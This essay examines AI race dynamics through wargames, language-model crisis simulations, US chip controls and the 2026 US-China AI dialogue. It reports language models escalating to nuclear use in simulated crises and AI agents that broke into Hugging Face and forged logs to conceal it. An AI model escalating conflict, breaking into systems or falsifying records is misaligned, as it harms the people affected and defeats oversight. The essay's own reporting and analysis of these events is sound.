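When all research was public, the companies almost always raced. In most games governments also competed by funding or otherwise backing companies, and in a large minority they competed directly, usually after taking control of a company. In quite a few games the trailing side attacked to stop the leader from finishing, and a few games included the use of nuclear weapons. In about a third of the most recent games China seized Taiwan's chip factories, mainly to get computing power.

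Few games produced an agreement to slow development or to develop the technology jointly. When teams did reach an agreement, the facilitator could privately ask each one whether it would comply. The facilitator made cheating harder if the players had put more effort into verification. Usually at least one team with significant research capacity cheated. Agreements made in a hurry near the end of a game often broke down and were followed by cyberattacks or war.

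In almost every game, the facilitator asked the team about to deploy transformative AI whether it wanted to wait because of safety concerns, and no team did. If these had been 40 independent trials, the true rate of waiting among similar players would probably be below about 7%. The same three people ran every game, so the trials were not fully independent. The result is still striking because many of the players already worried about AI safety.

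### What came before cooperation

Games usually ended better when players had recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns, and agreed on strict verification. Sometimes they had also paused development before anyone was close to transformative AI. Cooperation was easier once a government controlled its own companies, since American companies in particular often broke their promises in secret.

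The facilitators came to think that a promise of autonomy was often essential. A trailing team was less likely to attack if the leading team had agreed that losing countries could keep their own governments and values. This is similar to leaving the loser a share of the prize in the models of Tan and of Roussel and colleagues. Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit that it has the same weakness, which is that the winner could break the promise.

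Some of these lessons seem to have surprised the game's designers. Over four years they became much more worried that AI could lead directly to war. They also became more willing to accept China winning, provided that Western countries kept their autonomy. One reason was that players representing China were usually at least as careful about safety as those representing the United States. Surprising results are the most useful ones from a game, because the designers are less likely to have built them in deliberately.

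### What the rules may have produced

The designers built part of the race into the game. Companies get ahead unless governments act early, and technology progresses faster than the designers thought most likely. The designers also describe the game as implicitly zero-sum. The fact that companies raced under these rules is therefore weak evidence about whether real companies would.

The safety rule also matters because a second racer adds danger, as in the original worked example. A team that cared enough about catastrophe should therefore have waited even if its rival went ahead. Either the players didn't care that much about an invented catastrophe, or they expected the dice to favor them, or waiting was pointless because the game was about to end. A player who waits on the last turn has no later chance to act, unlike a real government, which can try again next year.

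The players were also an unusual group, mostly young, educated and well off, whom the facilitators found through networks of people interested in AI risk. The recorded locations were in Europe, the United States and Singapore, and eight games were entirely online. The Chinese government's apparent caution in the games therefore mostly reflected how Europeans or Americans imagined it would act. The facilitators even doubted that American players could switch convincingly between presidents of different parties.

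Records are another weakness. The facilitators completed a standard form for only 17 of the 43 games and relied heavily on memory for the others. The same three people designed the game, judged it, interpreted it and helped write the paper. The paper mostly describes frequency with phrases like "often" or "in a few games" instead of numbers. They are open about these limits. Their results are useful for identifying what could happen, especially that the losing side may attack, but are a poor basis for estimating how likely each outcome is.

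### Exercises for officials

Government exercises might use more realistic players, but the results are often secret. RAND published some lessons from its exercises in *Infinite Potential* (2025). Participants played senior American officials responding to a wave of cyberattacks, without knowing at first whether a foreign government, a terrorist group or an AI system outside anyone's control was responsible. They found it hard to choose a response until they had settled that question.

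This exercise was about managing a crisis, so it provides little evidence about how often states race. But it casts doubt on an assumption in most models of a race, that everyone can recognize a catastrophe and knows whose project caused it. If officials can mistake an accident for an attack, a shared danger could lead to war instead of cooperation, a risk also raised in the earlier discussion of sabotage.

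*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), by Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, gives better evidence on a related question because it reports on a war game with 580 human players. The game varied whether teams had a secret way to hack an enemy's nuclear command system and whether their own system was vulnerable. Fear of being vulnerable did not lead teams to use nuclear weapons early. The greater danger came from teams that were too confident in their cyberweapon, because they planned more aggressive attacks on the enemy's forces.

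This result is evidence against the simple idea that an unknown danger makes states strike first. It fits the American experience of the late 1940s, when overconfidence did more harm than fear. But a vulnerability in an existing system is much less mysterious than superintelligence, and the players could still rely on their nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

### When language models play the states

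Researchers can run many more games if AI models play the governments. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models each play eight invented countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up their weapons and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons.

Newer models have not clearly become more peaceful. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London made three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, lead rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose what to say and what to do, which could differ. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model ever surrendered or made a substantial concession, although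 the rules allowed both. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained when a game had no fixed end but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

That last result may help explain the final turns of *Intelligence Rising*. It also suggests that scenarios with a fixed date for superintelligence may exaggerate how aggressively states would act, since real governments seldom know when a race will end.

A team led by Benjamin Jensen tested seven AI models on 400 foreign policy scenarios in the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (2025). Some models recommended escalation much more often than others, and the models often suggested less forceful action when advising China and Russia than when advising the United States and Britain. Researchers who use only one model could therefore mistake its tendencies for patterns in international politics.

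*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, is the most useful comparison of language models with people. It compared how 214 national security experts, playing in teams, and language models simulating similar teams responded to a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly matched the experts', but differed significantly on particular actions and could be more aggressive. The simulated experts also agreed with each other too readily. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, though such traits would presumably affect the decisions of a real cabinet.

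Payne's models look even less like people in this respect. Reid Pauly's *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) examined American war games from the early Cold War and found that the officials and experts who played them were reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Those games had different rules and stakes from Payne's, so the contrast is only suggestive. But models learn partly from novels and strategic theory, where nuclear weapons are used far more often than they have been since 1945, and they may treat an invented crisis as another such text.

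Language models are therefore poor substitutes for governments, but they are useful for testing a game's design. A designer can run the same crisis hundreds of times, with and without a deadline, to see whether that one rule determines the outcome. But this is closer to interviewing one person hundreds of times than hundreds of people once. The results would be more directly relevant if governments began taking advice from such systems in real crises.

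### A better game

Nearly all of this evidence on AI races comes from people who already took the dangers of advanced AI seriously. *AI 2027* drew on tabletop exercises, and the players in *Intelligence Rising* came from groups interested in AI risk. Both suggest that a close race leads to reckless choices, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent sources would be.

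A better test would change one rule at a time. Designers would randomly assign some groups to play for a decisive prize and others for a modest one. They could separately vary whether an accident harms everyone, whether rivals can inspect each other, and whether players know when the game will end. The players should include former officials from China and the United States, each playing their own country. Observers who did not design the game should record every offer, agreement and betrayal, using definitions they set in advance.

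This would take many games. Suppose inspections raised the share of games ending in a lasting agreement from 20% to 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting even that large an effect by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 39 games with inspections and 39 without. That total is nearly twice the number of games the *Intelligence Rising* team ran in four years. Researchers could use language models to help choose which rules are worth testing in that many games.

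Paying players for good results would give them something to lose, but nobody can make a player fear extinction or conquest. Researchers could still test whether the size of the payment changes behaviour. If players became more careful when they had more to lose, the recklessness of unpaid players would be poor evidence of how governments would behave.

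## How governments have responded to advanced AI so far

Governments have more at stake in their decisions about advanced AI than players in a simulation game, so their behaviour is better evidence. However, there is only one case to study, and it is not over. During 2026 the United States made it harder for China to get the computing power AI needs, but also agreed with China to talk about the dangers of AI.

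### What each view predicts

| | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Realists** | Each state tries to deny its rival the main ingredients of AI, and accepts only agreements that cost it little | A leading state accepts a limit on its own most advanced systems |
| **Institutionalists** | Rivals cooperate where an accident could hurt both, first by exchanging information and later through promises they can check | The shared danger becomes obvious, but they still don't talk or never get beyond talking |
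| **Constructivists** | Policy changes when leaders describe the technology or each other differently | New descriptions and warmer relations leave policy as it was |

These predictions overlap. An emergency hotline fits institutionalism because it deals with a shared danger, and realism because it restricts nobody.

It is also easy to fit a theory to past events, so a forecast made in advance deserves more weight. China Books Review's *Before parity* forecast that the United States would probably return to stricter chip controls to stop China from soon matching Mythos, an Anthropic model that many officials regarded as a powerful cyberweapon. It also suggested a bargain in which important Chinese firms could use Mythos under supervision to find weaknesses in their own software, in exchange for Chinese restraint. This resembles the deal that Stafford and Trager modelled. The forecast about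 chip controls came true in November 2026, but neither government has announced such a bargain.

### Chips and rented computing power

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has changed the rules several times since. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited sales to much of the world, but the Trump administration never enforced it. By November 2026 the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese firms could buy was the second-tier H200, and they needed a licence to buy it.

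Chinese firms could still rent computing power from data centres in other countries. On 16 November the Commerce Department released a rule to close this gap. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. That limit is low, since one data centre that Elon Musk's xAI opened in 2024 had about 100,000 H100s.

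The rule exempts systems that recommend products or social media posts from licensing, and gives data centres that already serve Chinese companies 90 days to get permission. Officials will consider applications case by case, so the government can tighten or relax the restriction without writing a new rule, which may be useful in negotiations.

China has long objected to such controls. At the first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, American officials wanted to discuss AI escaping human control. The Chinese delegation dismissed this as almost theoretical and turned to export controls, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, recalls that China saw any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

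After the November rule, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month. China could also restrict rare earth exports again, but that would break a trade truce that runs until 10 January 2027.

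The chip controls may also weaken themselves over time. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese firms had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips, though he thought they were probably many years behind. If they succeed, the United States will have delayed China but lost influence over it. The controls also do little to stop China from catching up through distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. In April the White House accused Chinese actors of copying American models this way.

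### Two accounts of one agreement

The Geneva talks produced no joint statement. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that the Geneva channel did not continue after the American administration changed.

Official contact resumed when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that China announced an AI dialogue between the two governments after the visit. Trump was less definite, telling an interviewer that it was "a little hard to say, 'Let's put on guardrails,' when we are competing". Xi visited Washington in September, and the White House published a summary of the two leaders' agreements on the 25th, the last day of the visit. China's Ministry of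 Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) a day later. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reproduces the American wording.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| **Purpose** | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
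| **Next exchange** | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| **Communication channel** | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| **Terminology** | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" | Not mentioned |

In this American usage, "super intelligence" means AI, including systems far weaker than the superintelligence that Hendrycks and colleagues or *The Manhattan Trap* discuss. The difference in names is harmless in an agreement to talk but could matter a great deal in an agreement to limit something.

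Neither text defines an incident, identifies who would answer a call or requires either government to report anything. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) also points out that it is unclear how serious an incident would have to be. By contrast, a 1971 agreement required the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other at once of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, so neither side could have had much doubt about which incidents it covered.

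Experts interviewed by VOA, the American state broadcaster, suggested what the channel between the two governments might cover. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought it might be enough for an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) to gain unauthorised access to websites in either country. He added that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, because otherwise it might not know about them.

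A channel could help officials find out who or what had caused a cyberattack, which was the problem in RAND's exercise. But a government that had ordered an attack could use the channel to claim that its AI had escaped. An honest government would need evidence that it was telling the truth, and might not have any. The AI agents that broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July forged logs to try to hide what they had done. Convincing evidence might also reveal how a laboratory works or where its security is weak, a difficulty Coe and Vaynman found with arms inspections.

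### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Before the meeting, Bessent said the two sides would advance the new dialogue there. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, he said he expected them to exchange advice on testing advanced models before release.

According to the Chinese account of the meeting, the two countries would cooperate more on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough. Bessent spoke the next day of an understanding on military AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Neither that report nor the Bloomberg account in The Straits Times mentions a separate session of the dialogue, so it is unclear from them whether the promised November round took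 place.

Bessent first described the military understanding as requiring humans to be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then said no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. A system that automatically shoots down incoming missiles might break the first rule but not the second. "Involved" could mean approving every strike, or approving a plan once and letting the machine carry it out.

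Even the narrower version goes further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But it rests on one official's spoken account. Outsiders also couldn't easily check it, because a software change may be enough to let a weapon that requires human approval operate without it. The narrower version probably also requires little sacrifice, since few generals would want to let a machine start a war.

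As of early December, the leaders' next chance to meet is the G20 summit of large economies, scheduled for 14 and 15 December according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). Much of the business left for the summit concerns tariffs and the trade truce. The United States has also made deregulation a central theme of its G20 presidency, so the summit seems an unlikely place to agree on limits for AI.

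The United States and China have already cooperated on AI regulation in one sense. At a G20 meeting in North Carolina in early September, China signed the American-backed Carolina Principles, which discourage rules written specifically for AI. The two rivals agreed to leave their companies freer, whereas theories of a technology race usually treat joint restraint as the alternative to competition.

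### The United Nations and states outside the race

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members assess evidence about AI's risks, opportunities and effects but do not make rules. Such a panel could help rivals who disagree about the danger, if they all trust its findings. But when the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, by 117 votes to 2, the United States voted against the appointments. The panel also can't force companies to reveal what they know about their newest systems.

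In September 2026 Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, briefed the UN Security Council. At the United Nations that same month, Trump rejected international control of AI. His position is consistent with his agreement with Xi, which gives no third country or international body a say over American companies. It differs sharply from the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed international control of atomic energy.

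China, by contrast, publicly favours a central role for the United Nations and rules based on broad consensus. This position suits China because it is behind in the technology but has many diplomatic partners, and it risks little by taking this position while the United States is certain to object.

Efforts to ban some autonomous weapons have also suffered a setback. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. The Secretary-General wanted a binding treaty by 2026, but states have not concluded one. The main talks work by consensus, so a single military power can block an agreement that more than a hundred states want. Trump and Xi could reach their understanding more easily because it is not binding and only the two of them had to agree.

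Poorer states have different interests from either superpower. A country with no advanced AI company can't win the race, and it makes little difference to that country whether China or the United States does. But it may lose a great deal if both keep the benefits to themselves. Its government may therefore worry less about an AI escaping control in 2030 than about getting chips, electricity and trained staff now, and about whether foreign companies will own the systems its hospitals and banks depend on.

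For a poor country, a pause by the two leading AI powers would reduce the risk of an accident in which the country had no say, but might also delay a medicine or a cheap way of teaching children. A treaty that let only existing AI powers continue would probably meet the same objection as the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Rivalry between the superpowers already affects countries outside the race. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because American officials fear the chips could end up in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exemption for qualifying American companies. An Indonesian firm may therefore need a licence to buy chips that an American competitor could install in the same city without one. Singapore is rich, but for the other four countries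 the most immediate danger from AI may be that American security policy keeps them from using it.

### What prompted the talks

The talks followed several alarming events, but the order in which things happened means that those events cannot fully explain the talks.

| 2026 | AI companies | Diplomacy |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | Anthropic reveals Mythos | Before the May summit, officials discuss reviving talks on an emergency channel; on 19 May China announces a dialogue |
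| July | AI agents built on OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | By 21 July the governments are planning talks for September |
| Late August and early September | OpenAI and outside researchers describe the July attack; staff at AI companies call for "pacing the frontier" | Officials work on an agenda that includes AI cyberattacks |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier" | Talks are already in preparation |
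| 19–25 September | | Negotiators discuss AI; Trump and Xi agree on the dialogue and the channel |

The two leaders decided in May to hold talks, so the July attack, the staff letter and Amodei's essay can't have caused that decision. The idea of an emergency channel also predates all three. Sullivan says Xi and his foreign minister supported one in 2023, and American officials were discussing reviving it shortly before the May summit. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) shows that the plan for September was public more than a month before OpenAI and the researchers gave their account of the attack.

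Mythos is a better candidate, because officials said that shared alarm over the model in Beijing and Washington had prompted the discussions in May. That is stronger evidence than timing alone. The two governments also had other reasons to talk. Leaders need something to announce at a summit, and *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reports that Chinese officials saw the AI talks as a major result of Xi's visit. Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead made it easier for him to approve the talks. China also had an interest in any talks that might slow new export controls.

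The later events may have changed what the governments discussed. In May, Bessent spoke mainly of keeping powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state groups. By September, the United States also wanted to cooperate on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks and had suggested that laboratories in both countries share information to prevent them. China's internet regulator had begun to warn publicly about "extreme AI loss of control risks", a danger that Chinese officials had dismissed as academic two years earlier. The break-in at Hugging Face probably made both governments more willing to describe the channel as one for "incidents", but neither has said so, and Mythos alone might have had the same effect.

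There is less evidence that the letter or the essay influenced the agreement. Both mainly called for slower development, and Amodei also wanted outside evaluators inside AI companies. Neither government's text mentions either proposal. The letter and essay may have influenced companies, voters and members of Congress, and a later agreement could still call for slower development. Polls suggest that many Americans would support stricter rules.

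Mythos also seems to have encouraged competition. Washington feared that China would soon have a model as good at breaking into computers, which was a reason both to talk to China and to limit its computing power. The chip rule had other causes too, including claims that smugglers were diverting Nvidia chips to China and the prospect of a more critical Congress. But a government can fear both a technology and a rival when the rival may soon have that technology.

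### Talks and controls together

The chip rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Bessent therefore led the American side of the AI talks while running a department that had helped write the restrictions. He saw no contradiction, and said that competition had nothing to do with keeping humans in charge of major military operations.

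Realism fits this record best so far. The United States is trying to preserve its lead, China is trying to end its dependence on American chips, and neither has accepted a limit on its most advanced systems. Either could keep the agreements they have made with little sacrifice, or break them with almost no consequences. A strict realist would still have trouble explaining why the United States sells China any advanced chips. Part of the explanation is that officials disagree, as Bessent and the Commerce Secretary have over chip restrictions. Realism explains little about such disagreements because it treats each state as a single actor.

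Institutionalists can point out that the talks did not require friendship. A participant in an unofficial dialogue told Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) that it took place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". Institutionalists can also fairly say that it is too early to expect inspections from a process that began in May, but this makes their view hard to test for now. The channel would count as real cooperation if one government used it to admit an embarrassing accident that the other had not yet discovered. If the governments do not use the channel during several such accidents, or if it disappears when the next president takes office, realists will have the better explanation.

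Controls and talks could help each other. Under the November rule, chip suppliers are expected to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers. Governments would need similar information to enforce a joint limit on the largest AI systems. But the United States is collecting it to exclude China, which may make Chinese officials suspicious of any treaty that relies on the same records.

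Constructivism has a mixed record here. The United States and China still differ over whether AGI is the goal, but Chinese officials take loss of control more seriously than they did in 2024. This looks like a change of belief, but AI became much more capable in the two years after 2024, so the officials may have been responding to new evidence.

Warmer relations between the leaders have so far changed little. Xi met Trump at the airport with an embrace and Trump called him a friend, but the chip rule took effect the next day. Their friendliness may have kept China from retaliating immediately. Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but that is a weak basis for managing AI because the technology will outlast them both.
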